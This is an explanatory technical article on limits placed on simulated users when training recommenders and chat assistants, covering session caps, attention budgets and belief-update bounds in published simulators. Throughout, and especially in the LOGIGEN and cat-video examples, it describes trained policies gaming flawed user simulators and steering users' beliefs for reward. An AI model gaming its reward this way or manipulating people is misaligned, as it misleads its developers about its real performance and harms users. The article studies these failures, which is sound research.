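# Behavioral Plausibility Bounds on Simulated Users: Session Length, Attention and Belief Change

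## Why simulated users are given behavioral limits

A simulated user, or *user model*, is a program that stands in for a person while engineers build or test another system. Developers of recommender systems, which pick the videos, articles or products someone sees next, have used them for years. Developers of chat assistants now do the same, usually by telling a language model to play a customer or a student. The user model takes in what the system shows or says and returns a click, a reply, a rating or a changed belief. The system chooses its next move using a rule called its *policy*, which a learning algorithm usually produces by trial and error.

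A *plausibility bound* is a limit on the user model's behavior that data on real people can justify. For example, a bound might cap how long a simulated visit lasts or how far one message can shift a simulated user's opinion. Developers add these limits because a policy trained by trial and error learns to trigger any user-model response that earns reward, including responses no real person would give.

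### Why developers simulate people, and how the loop runs

The obvious alternative to simulation is to experiment on real users, which is slow. Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *RECSIM*, which describes a simulation platform built at Google, point to advertising experiments in which users' responses to ad quality shifted over months. Experimenting on real users is also risky, because a policy that learns by trial and error has to try bad options, and in a live system it tries them on people. Recorded data are of limited help because they show how people reacted to what they saw, but give little evidence of how they would have reacted to something else. Simulation avoids much of this. It costs less, scales, and, as Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, keeps undertrained models away from people.

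RecSim is a simple example of the usual simulation loop. The simulator reads the user's current state, including interests and satisfaction that are hidden from the recommendation policy, and gathers the available items. It passes the items and the visible part of the state to the policy, which returns a short list. A choice model then uses the full state to draw the user's response. The user model updates its state based on that response, and the policy learns from it. The loop repeats until the session ends.

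In symbols, if *z* is the user's state, *A* the list shown and *c* the choice, the developer has to supply two probability distributions:

- *p*(*c*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁), how the user responds;
- *p*(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁, *A*ₜ, *c*ₜ), how the response changes the user.

The reward is some function of the responses, such as minutes watched, and training maximizes its expected total. Every part of that total depends on the two distributions, so the policy can increase its reward by exploiting an error in either one.

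### How a policy finds an exploit

In an invented example, a video feed's policy earns one point per clip watched. The simulated user initially watches a clip on a given topic with probability 0.6, and each clip it watches on that topic closes a tenth of the gap between that probability and 1. The probability falls back toward 0.6 when the feed shows other topics, so a mixed feed stays near 0.6. The model leaves out that people get tired and get bored of one subject. Over a session of 1,000 clips, the mixed feed earns about 600 points. A feed of only cat videos earns about 995, because the probability of watching passes 0.99 after roughly forty clips and never falls.

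This can happen without anyone planning it. Early in training the policy tries sequences more or less at random, runs of one topic score slightly better than mixtures, and each update makes longer runs more likely. If real viewers abandon the cat feed after a dozen clips and the mixed feed after thirty, the cat feed earns at most 12 points and the mixed feed about 18, so the simulator has ranked the two policies in the wrong order. The cat feed's advantage in simulation is then a *simulator exploit*, meaning a gain that comes from an error in the user model and would not occur with real people. A chat assistant rewarded for changing minds could exploit a user model even more easily if that model adopted whatever opinion the last message asserted. One assertion without any argument would earn the full reward, so training would never give the policy a reason to learn to argue.

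Something close to this happened in an experiment in *LOGIGEN* (2026), which presents a method for generating practice tasks for customer-service agents. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at two settings of "temperature", the amount of randomness in a model's wording. The agent's training reward rose faster and higher with the nearly deterministic customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked around training step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, although it stayed high with the original customer. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less reward in training but ended up scoring higher with GPT-4.1. *LOGIGEN* attributes this to the first agent having learned phrasings that drew hints or favorable replies from one particular model. The curves are consistent with this explanation but do not show which phrasings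 were responsible.

Testing an assistant with a second simulator does not replace testing it with people. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant against a language model told to role-play a user, and its score with that simulated user, as judged by other language models, rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With a different user model, which the team had fitted to real conversations, the trained assistant scored 72.9 and the untrained one 60.9, so more than half of the gain seemed to carry over. But when 283 people compared assistants, the trained one won 50.6% of its match-ups with the untrained one, which is no detectable improvement. The results are not directly comparable, since the people worked only on writing tasks and picked the reply they preferred. However, an assistant trained against the fitted user model, with the same judges, won 58.1%, so the choice of user model explains at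 least some of the failure.

One problem is that language models make very agreeable users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do customer-service tasks that simulated customers normally do. They found the simulated customers too cooperative and too alike, creating an "easy mode" that inflated agents' success rates. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents against learned user models and tests them on a panel of nine simulators, notes a related limitation, which is that simulators built on different model families may share the same biases.

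### Fictional weakness and real weakness

An exploit of the simulator and a manipulation that would work on real people can look the same inside the simulator, because in both the policy steers the user into a state where reward is plentiful. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how this arises in recommenders that optimize long-run engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so the recommender can get more reward by moving users toward those preferences. This is an exploit if real people's preferences would not move that way, which the simulator alone cannot show. If they would, the simulator has correctly exposed a danger.

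Simulated users who behave implausibly can make a recommender look more harmful than it is. Several audits of YouTube reported a drift toward extreme videos, but much of that drift came from using bots that clicked on whatever the site recommended. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, reproduced the drift in a small simulation with five political topics and a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. When users started from one far-right video and picked at random from the suggestions, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in twenty steps. The researchers then changed only the user model, so that users picked items in proportion to how much they valued them. Extreme topics no longer took a larger share than those users would have chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender.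 The researchers describe their model as something like an existence proof, and it is no more than that, but data from real people point the same way. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave bots the viewing histories of real users. Bots that then followed the recommendations ended up, on average, with less partisan viewing than bots that kept replaying what the real user had watched. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 participants on a YouTube-like site and found no detectable short-term polarization when they gave people more slanted recommendations.

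Liu and colleagues add that they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small vulnerable groups, so the opposite mistake is also possible. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm in connection with chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages but the mean is about 82, because a minority are very long. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking, often with the chatbot's encouragement. Because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm, the sample shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

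Suh and colleagues ended each simulated conversation after five exchanges, or ten messages, a limit that covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a large archive of real chatbot use. That limit seems sensible for training a general assistant. But at least half of the conversations in the harm logs run to 14 messages or more, and a safety test with the same limit would cut all of those short. A clean result would be falsely reassuring, since it would be due in large part to the limit, which removes a susceptibility that some people have. Any limit based on typical behavior will misrepresent atypical people in this way unless someone checks for it.

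A realistic user model does not establish whether a policy benefits anyone. *MIMESIS* notes that in persuasion tasks, achieving the assigned objective may conflict with the user's interests. A bound can remove gains that depend on unrealistic user behavior from the score, but the remaining gains may still come at the user's expense.

### What the bounds limit, and how firmly

Work on these limits focuses mostly on session length, attention, and changes in the user's interests or beliefs. A *session cap* is the largest number of steps or minutes one simulated visit may last. An *attention budget* is a stock of time or patience that each interaction reduces. The session ends when the stock runs out, so the policy's choices affect how quickly that happens (RecSim's example environments include a time budget of this kind). An *update-rate bound* limits how far a simulated interest or belief may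 move in one step. For a belief *b* on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound has the form |*b*ₜ₊₁ − *b*ₜ| ≤ δ.

Each of these limits can be hard or soft. Suppose the limit on belief change per message, δ, is 0.05, and the user model would otherwise move its belief by 0.30. A *hard bound* prevents this: the simulator clips the move to 0.05, ends the episode, or discards the case. A *soft bound* allows the move but subtracts a penalty from the policy's reward, equal to some rate λ times the excess of 0.25. If the policy gets one point per unit of belief moved, exceeding the limit lowers its total reward only when λ is greater than 1. With λ at 0.5, the large move nets 0.30 − 0.125 = 0.175 points, while stopping at the limit nets 0.05.

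There is also a choice about whom to restrain. All the bounds so far sit on the user model, and each amounts to a claim about people: they leave, they tire, they do not change their minds that fast. Carroll and colleagues put their limit on the policy. They first estimate how users' preferences would shift under a given recommender, and then compare this with a set of "safe shifts", such as the way preferences would drift if the recommendations were random. The penalty is the expected difference

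Σₜ E[ *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ],

where *x*ₜ is the item the user picks, *u*ₜ the preferences the policy has induced and *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. A policy scores badly if people enjoy its items only because it has changed their tastes. The simulated user stays as malleable as the data suggest. The price, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, is that the penalty will also fall on some harmless policies, because no list of safe shifts is complete.

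As a rough rule, if real users don't share a simulated user's susceptibility, the user model should be fixed, since a penalty on the policy would only work around a bug. If they do share it, the user model should keep it and the policy should be limited instead. Often nobody knows whether real users share the susceptibility. Bounding the simulated user is then the riskier choice, because it removes evidence of the susceptibility along with the behavior.

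### Simulators that never set out to be realistic

Some simulators would gain nothing from plausibility bounds. Ie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they did not aim to reflect user behavior with full fidelity and did not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in their simulator. They wanted stylized environments that isolate one difficulty at a time, such as satisfaction that changes very slowly, so that researchers could compare learning algorithms on it. They did plan to fit later user models to usage logs. An unrealistically patient user is not a defect in a stylized environment, provided nobody reads the resulting scores as forecasts.

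*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) goes further and makes its users implausible on purpose. Its "lazy" user always takes the top recommendation, which shows where the recommender leads someone who never resists it. The paper also argues for testing rare behavior. If even a few people are prone to skipping meals for dessert, it is worth knowing whether a food recommender would encourage them. Limiting these simulated users to typical behavior would ruin the test. The false alarms over YouTube arose because people read this kind of test as a prediction.

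Readers have to judge a bound by the simulator's purpose, and published work does not always make that easy. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), a critique of simulation research on recommender systems, argues that researchers use such varied methods, and report them in so little detail, that their results are hard to interpret or generalize.

### Two questions about any bound

When a simulator is meant to predict what people will do, or to train a policy that people will interact with, one question about any bound is what justifies the number. Suh and colleagues limit sessions to five exchanges, which is supported by the finding that 91% of real conversations end within that length. However, the conversations behind their main user model date from April 2023 to May 2024 and involve older assistants, so habits may have changed. *LOGIGEN* also sets a hard limit on session length, 50 turns,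 but does so to save computation. That limit is not a plausibility bound because it is not meant to reflect how people behave.

Limiting session length can leave the policy's choice unchanged. Suppose the developer of the cat-video simulator notices the 1,000-clip sessions and caps them at 30 clips, the point at which real viewers leave the mixed feed. The cat feed now earns about 25 points and the mixed feed 18, so the cat feed's advantage has shrunk from 395 points to 7. Training will still favor the cat feed because the simulator still omits boredom, a separate error that the cap doesn't fix.

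## Session caps and attention budgets

The 30-clip cap on the cat-video feed is the same for every session, whether the clips are good or bad. With an attention budget, good items can use up less of the user's patience, so training can reward the policy for finding them. But if good items restore too much time, the budget may no longer limit the session.

### A budget that good documents refund

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, built a user of this kind to test SlateQ, a learning method that estimates the long-run value of each item in a recommended list instead of the value of every possible list. The simulated user starts with 200 units of time. At each step the policy offers three documents. If the user opens none of them, the budget loses 0.5 units. If the user opens one, the budget loses 4 units, which is the document's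 length ℓ, less a bonus

*b* = (0.9 / 3.4) × 4 × *S* ≈ 1.06 *S*,

where *S* is the user's satisfaction with that document. The session ends when the budget reaches zero. If every document gave the same satisfaction and the user never skipped a list, the budget would buy the following:

| Satisfaction *S* | Net cost per document | Documents from 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7.18 | about 28 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 50 |
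| 2 | 1.88 | about 106 |
| 3 | 0.82 | about 243 |
| 3.4 | 0.40 | 500 |
| 3.78 | 0 | no limit |

At *S* = 3.4, the bonus restores 90% of the reading time each document deducts from the user's budget, so a budget of 200 units allows 2,000 units of reading. At about *S* = 3.78, the bonus restores all of it and the session never ends.

The formula doesn't cap satisfaction at 3.4, although the constants suggest that the designers expected it to stop there. Satisfaction is a weighted mix of the user's interest in the topic and the document's quality, and the experiments put all the weight on quality. The simulator draws quality from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, around a topic average. These averages range from −3 to 3. About 22% of the documents on the best topic would exceed 3.78 if the standard deviation were 1, and fewer than 1% would if it were 0.3.

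Ie and colleagues state that the bonus must stay below the document's length. This condition limits the session more than the 200-unit budget does, and a simulator has to enforce it by clipping the bonus. The bonus must stay at least a fixed amount below the length, because a budget that loses less and less at each step can shrink forever without reaching zero. If the bonus can never exceed a fraction *f* of the length, the longest possible session is 200 / (4 × (1 − *f*)) documents. Raising *f* from 0.90 to 0.95 lengthens it from 500 documents to 1,000, as doubling the budget would. As a backstop, the RecSim platform also ends an episode when it is "long enough", according to Ie and colleagues.

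Skipping a list also uses little of the user's budget, so a user who opens nothing can look at 400 lists before leaving. SlateQ's policy gains nothing from this because it earns no reward for ignored lists. But a policy that earned revenue for every list shown, as an advertising system might, could do very well in the same simulator by offering items nobody wants to open.

### Why training lengthened the sessions so little

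The trained policies produced sessions far shorter than 500 documents. Choosing lists at random gave an average return of 159.2, compared with 166.3 for a policy based only on the user's immediate response and 174.6 for the best SlateQ variant. If return measures time spent with documents, at four units each, the average session grew from about 40 documents with random lists to about 44 with the best SlateQ variant.

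The average quality of the documents was −0.59 under the random policy and −0.31 under the best one. The bonus was therefore negative on average even under the best policy, and a typical document used about 4.3 units of the budget rather than 4. This tended to shorten sessions rather than extend them.

The reason is probably the limited supply of good documents. Of the 20 topics, 14 have average quality between −3 and 0, and the other six between 0 and 3. At each step the simulator draws ten candidates, and the policy has to show three of them. If all topics are equally common, the topic averages have a mean of −0.6, which fits the random policy's result. Under that assumption, fewer than three of the ten candidates come from the six good topics in about 38% of steps, so the policy has to fill the list with something worse. The best topic has no candidates in about 60% of steps and enough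 to fill the list in about 1%.

The user sees a document's topic but not its quality before opening it, and chooses according to interest, so even a list of excellent documents does not guarantee an excellent choice. The user's initial interests are unrelated to quality, though each document it reads shifts its interest in that topic. In a separate comparison, a conventional learning method reached slightly higher average quality than a SlateQ variant (−0.51 against −0.53) but a lower return (164.2 against 170.7). Ie and colleagues attribute this to a poor trade-off between quality and what the user wanted to read.

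A larger budget would have raised every policy's return roughly in proportion, so the percentage gain from training would not have grown much. More candidates might have increased that gain. These experiments kept the number at ten, so the explanation rests on the arithmetic above, and imperfect learning may account for part of the shortfall. Still, reusing this simulated user with a bigger catalogue calls for care. With 1,000 candidates per step, about the number in the YouTube system the same team worked on, around 50 would come from the best topic each time. The policy could then repeatedly fill lists with documents of quality 3 or better, and a budget that had looked tight would allow sessions of several hundred documents.

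The team also tested a SlateQ variant on a small share of YouTube's users for three weeks. Those users' sessions had more engagement time than the sessions of users who got the existing recommender. This is good evidence for the learning method, but the policy learned from records of real visits, not from the simulated user, so the result has no bearing on whether 200 units or a 90% refund resembles real users' patience.

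### Patience that runs out

*KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator fitted to logs from the short-video app Kuaishou. The simulated user starts each session with patience equal to the maximum session length, loses some with each request for videos, and leaves when it falls to a threshold. According to the paper, patience falls faster when recommendations are less satisfying. In the appendix, the starting patience and the maximum length both come from the same list of values between 5 and 30, and the threshold is 1.

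The published algorithm does the opposite of what the text describes. It subtracts the reward from patience at each step, and the reward ranges from −1, when the user hates a video, to 6, when the user gives every positive signal. A user who starts with 20 units of patience and gives every positive signal each time would leave after four requests, while one who hates every video would grow more patient with each request and stay until the session reached its maximum length.

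The benchmark results suggest that the error is in the printed line and not in the simulator that produced them. Four learning algorithms reached these averages:

| Algorithm | Requests per visit | Reward per request |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 14.02 | 0.595 |
| TD3 | 14.63 | 0.648 |
| DDPG | 14.89 | 0.684 |
| HAC | 14.98 | 0.690 |

Visits get longer as rewards rise, consistent with the text. The averages roughly fit a rule in which users start with 20 units of patience and each request uses up 2 minus the reward. That rule gives 14 requests at a reward of 0.595 and 15 at 0.690. With only four averages, other rules could fit equally well, so this mechanism is a guess. If it is right, a request with a reward of 2 would use no patience. KuaiSim would then have the same flaw as the SlateQ user, and only its maximum session length would guarantee that a session ends.

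The best algorithm Zhao and colleagues tried earned 16% more reward per request than the worst, and its visits were 7% longer. Most of the improvement therefore came from better responses rather than longer visits, which is reassuring about this limit, at least for the algorithms they tested.

*UOEP* (2024), which presents a method for exploring recommendations, uses a similar rule but also caps each visit at 20 rounds. Patience falls faster after poor lists, and the visit ends early if it reaches zero. Another possible design would need no separate cap. Patience would fall by an amount *p* after a positive response and by a larger amount *q* otherwise, and the visit would end once patience dropped below 1. Because patience would fall even after a perfect recommendation, every visit would have a maximum length. With a starting patience of 20, *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, a visit would last between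 10 and 20 requests. The ratio of *q* to *p* would determine how much a policy could gain by lengthening the visit, which would make the rule easy to check against real data.

The maximum session length should be based on the distribution of real visits rather than on performance in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues trained one algorithm with maximum lengths from 5 to 30 and got the best result at 20, where users came back soonest. The other settings gave average return times of 2.2 to 2.3 days. The cap therefore affects the score by enough to matter when the differences between algorithms are small, but this result does not show that people stop at 20.

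### The wait until the next visit

KuaiSim also models what happens after the user leaves. It computes a probability *p* that the user returns the next day by adding a term for the person, a term for everyone, and half the reward. If the user stays away that day, the same probability applies to the following day, so the chance of returning on day *d* is

(1 − *p*)^(*d*−1) × *p*.

Zhao and colleagues limit the wait to ten days because almost none of the returns in their logs came later. The limit hardly matters for frequent users. With *p* = 0.6, only about one return in 10,000 would come after day ten, compared with 35% with *p* = 0.1. The paper mentions less active people who may come back only after several weeks, and the ten-day limit excludes them. The limit can cover nearly all logged returns and still exclude a good number of users, because someone who visits daily contributes about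 thirty returns a month and someone who visits monthly contributes one.

The printed algorithm is also odd in that its reward term uses only the request at which the user leaves. A policy trained to bring people back quickly could show ordinary videos for most of the visit and save its best ones for when the user's patience is about to run out. A strong ending may bring real viewers back, but the simulator would reward this strategy whether or not it does.

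In the paper, users return after an average of 1.89 to 2.04 days under three methods. *Online simulator for RL-based recommendation*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists 3.48 to 3.57 days for the same methods. The methods rank in the same order in both sources, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the number of days.

### Budgets that differ between users

If all users leave after the same number of steps, a policy can learn when sessions end and plan around it. Random budgets remove that fixed endpoint and account for some people having more time than others. *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2025) simulates shoppers using data from the online retailer Alibaba. Each shopper gets a random number of seconds, and each of the 30 items on a page takes a random time to assess, drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 seconds. An item takes 50 seconds on average, so a shopper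 with 100 seconds has time to assess about two.

The budgets follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal one, which gives most shoppers moderate budgets and a few very large ones. The location parameter runs from 100 to 500 and the scale is 0.5. Taking the location as the median budget in seconds, 95% of shoppers in the tightest setting have between 38 and 266 seconds. (In the usual notation the location is the median of the *logarithm*, and a value of 100 would give shoppers far more time than the age of the universe.)

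The randomness conceals less than it might, because the policy's input includes the remaining budget. A live system would have to infer this from signs such as scrolling speed. The way the simulator charges for time is a bigger problem. The whole idea is that people spend time assessing an item before deciding whether to click. Yet the printed update is

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ − *c* × *r*ₜ,

where *u* is the remaining budget, *c* the item's cost and *r* is 1 if the shopper engages and 0 otherwise. An item the shopper looks at and rejects costs nothing. SlateQ's half-unit charge for an ignored list is small, but it does at least make boring people expensive.

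Policies that planned ahead fitted more items into the shopper's budget than a short-sighted baseline did. With SARSA, one of the two learning methods, clicks did not change significantly from that baseline, although stronger planning beat weaker planning when budgets were small or medium. With Q-learning, the other method, many more items fit the budget, but clicks did not rise to match. If rejected items are free, fitting in more of them achieves little. Chakrabarty and Pal describe the results as preliminary, and the changes they want to make include replacing the made-up costs and having budgets respond to satisfaction.

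### Boredom and fatigue

None of these budgets models the boredom that the cat-video simulator lacks. *SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024), a simulator for comparing recommendation methods, does so with a rule based on recent clicks. It takes up to ten of the user's most recent clicks from the last five steps and counts how many share a main topic. If the count passes a threshold of five, the user is bored for five steps. In one variant, the user loses interest only in that topic. The experiments use the other variant, in which the user loses interest in everything, as if it had left the platform and come back later.

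As written, the rule requires *more than* five clicks on a topic. When the policy shows one item at a time, five steps can contain at most five clicks, so the user would never get bored. The results are consistent with a threshold of exactly five clicks. A policy that always showed the best match for the user's current interests had a return of about 50 over 100 steps, and the user was bored for about half of them. A repeating cycle of five clicks and five steps of boredom would produce the same figures. A policy trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, learned to vary its recommendations and reached a return of about 70.

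This rule would end the pure cat feed, but not a feed that repeats four cat clips and one dog clip. No five steps in a row would contain five cat clips, so the user would never be bored. The rule also doesn't limit total time. Every session lasts 100 steps, so boredom reduces the policy's clicks without shortening the visit. Deffayet and colleagues say explicitly that they are not trying to simulate the human mind, and a crude rule may be enough for comparing algorithms.

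Ending the session when the user gets bored is harsher, and it makes avoiding boredom far more valuable. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) reports an experiment in an environment based on Kuaishou data, where a hidden rule ended the session depending on how much a video's tags overlapped with those of earlier videos. An ordinary trained policy kept the user for about 8.1 recommendations and earned a reward of 0.467 per recommendation. The researchers then used a language model's explanations of past sessions to approximate the hidden rule, and blocked recommendations that would break the approximate rule. When that rule looked back five steps, sessions lasted 12.3 recommendations and the reward per recommendation rose to 0.546. When it looked back over the whole session, the user stayed for all 30 steps the environment allowed, but the reward per recommendation fell to 0.442.

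Total return in that last case was 13.249, against 3.773 for the ordinary policy. The whole gain came from sessions that were 3.7 times as long, since the average recommendation had become slightly worse. Once the policy could reliably avoid boredom, only the 30-step cap limited session length. The gain is real if people will keep watching mediocre videos as long as the tags are fresh. It seems more likely that many would leave, in which case most of the gain is a simulator exploit.

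### How many visits in a day?

All these limits apply within a visit. With a cap of 20 requests, a user who visits ten times a day can make 200. This makes no difference to a policy rewarded only within one session, because there is no later visit for it to influence. It matters a lot when the reward covers daily use or retention, which companies tend to care about. The simulated SlateQ user made only one visit, but in the YouTube experiment the policy's objective covered several visits, with later engagement counting for less the longer the gap.

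KuaiSim is the only one of these simulators that models users who return for another session, but it cannot represent several visits in one day. Zhao and colleagues treat each day of a person's log as one session, and the shortest possible wait between sessions is a day. In SARDINE, every session belongs to a new user. Bored users can leave and come back within a session, but their interest is fully restored each time, no matter how often they have left.

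Chat assistants have the same gap. The people in the harm logs described earlier had about 250 conversations each, and shortening each conversation would not by itself have limited how many they started.

One way to close the gap is to let the attention budget carry over between visits and recover slowly. Suppose the SlateQ user regained 10 units an hour, up to the usual maximum of 200. Over a long period, it could then use an average of at most 240 units a day, enough for 60 documents of neutral quality, however it divided its reading into sessions. A 90% refund would still raise that to 600 documents, so the refund would need its own limit. The recovery rate would have to come from records of the same people returning several times in a day. Kuaishou's logs record the time between requests on the same day, but KuaiSim merges those requests into one session.

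## Limits on how fast simulated interests and beliefs change

A policy that cannot lengthen a session can still change the user during it. The cat-video feed earned its high score this way, since each clip made the simulated viewer more likely to watch the next one. An update-rate bound limits such changes. It can be a fixed cap on each step, a step size that depends on the user's current state, or a rule that the user ignores opinions too far from its own. Probability theory also limits how much a rational person's belief can move in total, on average.

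### A fixed cap on each step

The simplest bound is the clip, |*b*ₜ₊₁ − *b*ₜ| ≤ δ, which cuts any larger change down to δ. It would have very little effect in the cat-video simulator. The viewer's largest step is the first, which closes a tenth of the gap between 0.6 and 1, a change of 0.04, so a cap of 0.05 never applies. A cap of 0.01 applies for the first thirty videos the viewer watches, but the viewer's interest in cats still approaches 1, only slightly later, and the cat feed's score over 1,000 videos falls only from about 995 to about 988.

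Clipping also hides differences between messages. If two messages would each move the belief by more than δ, they get the same reward, even when one is a bare assertion and the other a careful argument.

The amount of evidence needed to change a belief *b* by δ depends on where the belief starts. To go from 0.50 to 0.55, a rational person needs evidence that is about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Going from 0.94 to 0.99 takes evidence that is 6.3 times as likely. A developer can correct for this by capping the change in the log-odds, ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)), instead of the change in *b*. A cap that lets a belief rise from 0.50 to 0.55 then lets it rise from 0.94 only to 0.95. With many interests, the developer must also decide whether δ limits each interest separately or the whole profile. If one item can shift twenty interests by δ each, the profile can move a Euclidean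 distance of √20 × δ, or about 4.5δ.

### Steps that depend on the current interest

The simulated user that Ie and colleagues built to test SlateQ has interests between −1 and 1. When it reads a document, its interest *I* in that topic moves up or down by a step based on

Δ(*I*) = (−*y*|*I*| + *y*) × (−*I*),

with *y* = 0.3 in the experiments. The size of the step is therefore *y*(1 − |*I*|)|*I*|. Ie and colleagues write that this makes entrenched interests change less than neutral ones, and they describe *y* as the fraction of the distance to the maximum that one update covers. A step that matched this description would be *y*(1 − |*I*|), without the last factor, and the two differ a lot:

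| Interest *I* | Step under the printed formula | Step matching the description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.030 |

Under the printed formula, an exactly neutral interest never moves, and interests change fastest at 0.5. Raising an interest from 0.05 past 0.5 takes eleven consecutive upward steps under the formula, compared with two under the description.

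The formula also has a stronger limit that its designers probably didn't intend. A step is never larger than 30% of the interest, so an interest can never change sign. A user who mildly dislikes a topic cannot come to like it, however many excellent documents it reads. Starting interests are uniform between −1 and 1, so about half would stay negative. If the simulator ran the formula as printed, this could be another reason training improved so little on random lists.

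The sign of Δ is also a problem. The user adds Δ to its interest with probability (1 + *I*)/2 and subtracts it with probability (1 − *I*)/2. Ie and colleagues call the first case a positive change, but Δ is negative when the interest is positive. At *I* = 0.5, the interest falls to 0.425 with probability 0.75 and rises to 0.575 with probability 0.25, for an average change of −0.0375. At *I* = −0.5, it falls to −0.575 with probability 0.75 and rises to −0.425 with probability 0.25, for the same average change. Reading about a topic would therefore lower the user's interest in it on average, whether that interest started out positive or negative.

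The accompanying text suggests two different corrections. Ie and colleagues describe the nudge as slightly biased toward more interest. Dropping the minus sign would produce that bias, with an average change of +0.0375 at both 0.5 and −0.5. They also write that positive interests tend to become more positive and negative ones more negative. That requires using only the size of the step, not its sign, which gives an average change of +0.0375 at 0.5 and −0.0375 at −0.5. In their later paper on the RecSim platform, they report that users' interests shifted toward better topics when the policy found them. This would be hard to explain if reading always weakened interests, so the simulator probably ran something other than the printed formula. Anyone who rebuilds this user from the paper has to pick a version, and the choice determines whether a policy can cultivate an interest at all.

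This matters more than the exact value of *y*, because even tiny steps add up over a long session if they tend to go the same way. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) treats a user's interest as a dynamical system and derives conditions under which repeated exposure drives it to an extreme. Under those conditions, a cap on the step size only changes how long it takes to get there.

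In other models neutral users stay put by design. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study people who grow closer to content they enjoy and further from content they dislike. They represent both the person's preference *p* and the item *q* as arrows of length 1. After each item the preference becomes

*p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*,

rescaled to length 1. The product *p*·*q* measures how much the person likes the item, and η sets the speed. If the angle between the two arrows is θ, the update divides tan θ by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, an item at 45° pulls the preference 2.7° closer, one at 10° pulls it 0.9° closer, and one at a right angle, to which the person is indifferent, has no effect. The steps look modest, but 37 showings of the same item take a person from 80° to under 10°, or from a liking of 0.17 to one above 0.98.

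The designer chooses the speed of change. The documentation for SCOPE-RL's recommender simulator cites this model, and *Source code for recgym.envs.simulator.function* sets the default step size to 1.0. If that step size corresponds to η, six showings are enough.

### Ignoring distant opinions

Models of how opinions spread through groups offer a bound that depends on the message as well as on the user. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, proposed in 2000 that people influence each other only when they already roughly agree. Two people with opinions *x* and *x*′ meet. If the opinions differ by less than a threshold *d*, each person moves a fraction μ of the way toward the other:

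*x* ← *x* + μ(*x*′ − *x*), if |*x* − *x*′| < *d*.

Otherwise nothing happens. The fraction μ is at most 0.5. The reasoning is that people with very different views don't bother to discuss them, perhaps because they fail to understand each other or have conflicting interests. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, published a related rule in 2002. Each person takes the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε of their own, including their own:

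*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = average of *xⱼ*(*t*) over all *j* with |*xᵢ*(*t*) − *xⱼ*(*t*)| ≤ ε.

A developer can turn either rule into a user model by replacing the other people with the policy's messages. The largest possible step under the first rule is just under μ*d*. Under the second, it depends on how many messages the user sees. One message at the edge of the range moves the user by half of ε, but nine such posts in a feed move the user by nine tenths of ε. A policy that chooses the number of posts therefore partly controls the bound.

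Under these rules, unlike under a clip, a policy gains nothing by sending messages far from the user's current belief. For a user at 0.2 with *d* = 0.2 and μ = 0.25, a message at 0.9 has no effect, whereas a clip of 0.05 would have let it move the user to 0.25. The most effective message is just short of 0.4. It moves the user by almost 0.05, and the policy can then send a slightly higher one.

Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Opinion Control*, studied a speaker who states one opinion per period and tries to bring as many people as possible into a target range by a deadline. The others also influence each other, and they update their opinions by a standard rule such as bounded confidence. Finding the best sequence of opinions to state was extremely difficult, even with a handful of people and ten periods. The researchers could solve only some cases, and random search almost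 never found a good sequence.

Much of this difficulty arises because people move in and out of each other's range as the campaign proceeds. A policy talking to a single simulated user doesn't face that problem and only has to keep its messages just inside the user's threshold. A policy that learns by trial and error would easily find this strategy through random exploration, since every message inside the range moves the user somewhat and messages nearer the edge move the user more.

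The people in these models also take every statement at face value. A real person would probably notice if an assistant's opinion was always slightly ahead of their own and moved whenever theirs did. Hegselmann and colleagues mention that the speaker could be restricted to stating opinions close to their true one. An assistant with a fixed view of 0.5 that could only state opinions within 0.1 of it could never pull anyone above 0.6. This restriction limits the assistant's policy but doesn't make the user any harder to influence.

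Deffuant and colleagues found that the fraction μ mainly affects how long opinions take to settle, while the threshold *d* determines how many groups remain, roughly 1/(2*d*). Halving μ to make simulated users less impressionable would therefore mostly delay the same outcome.
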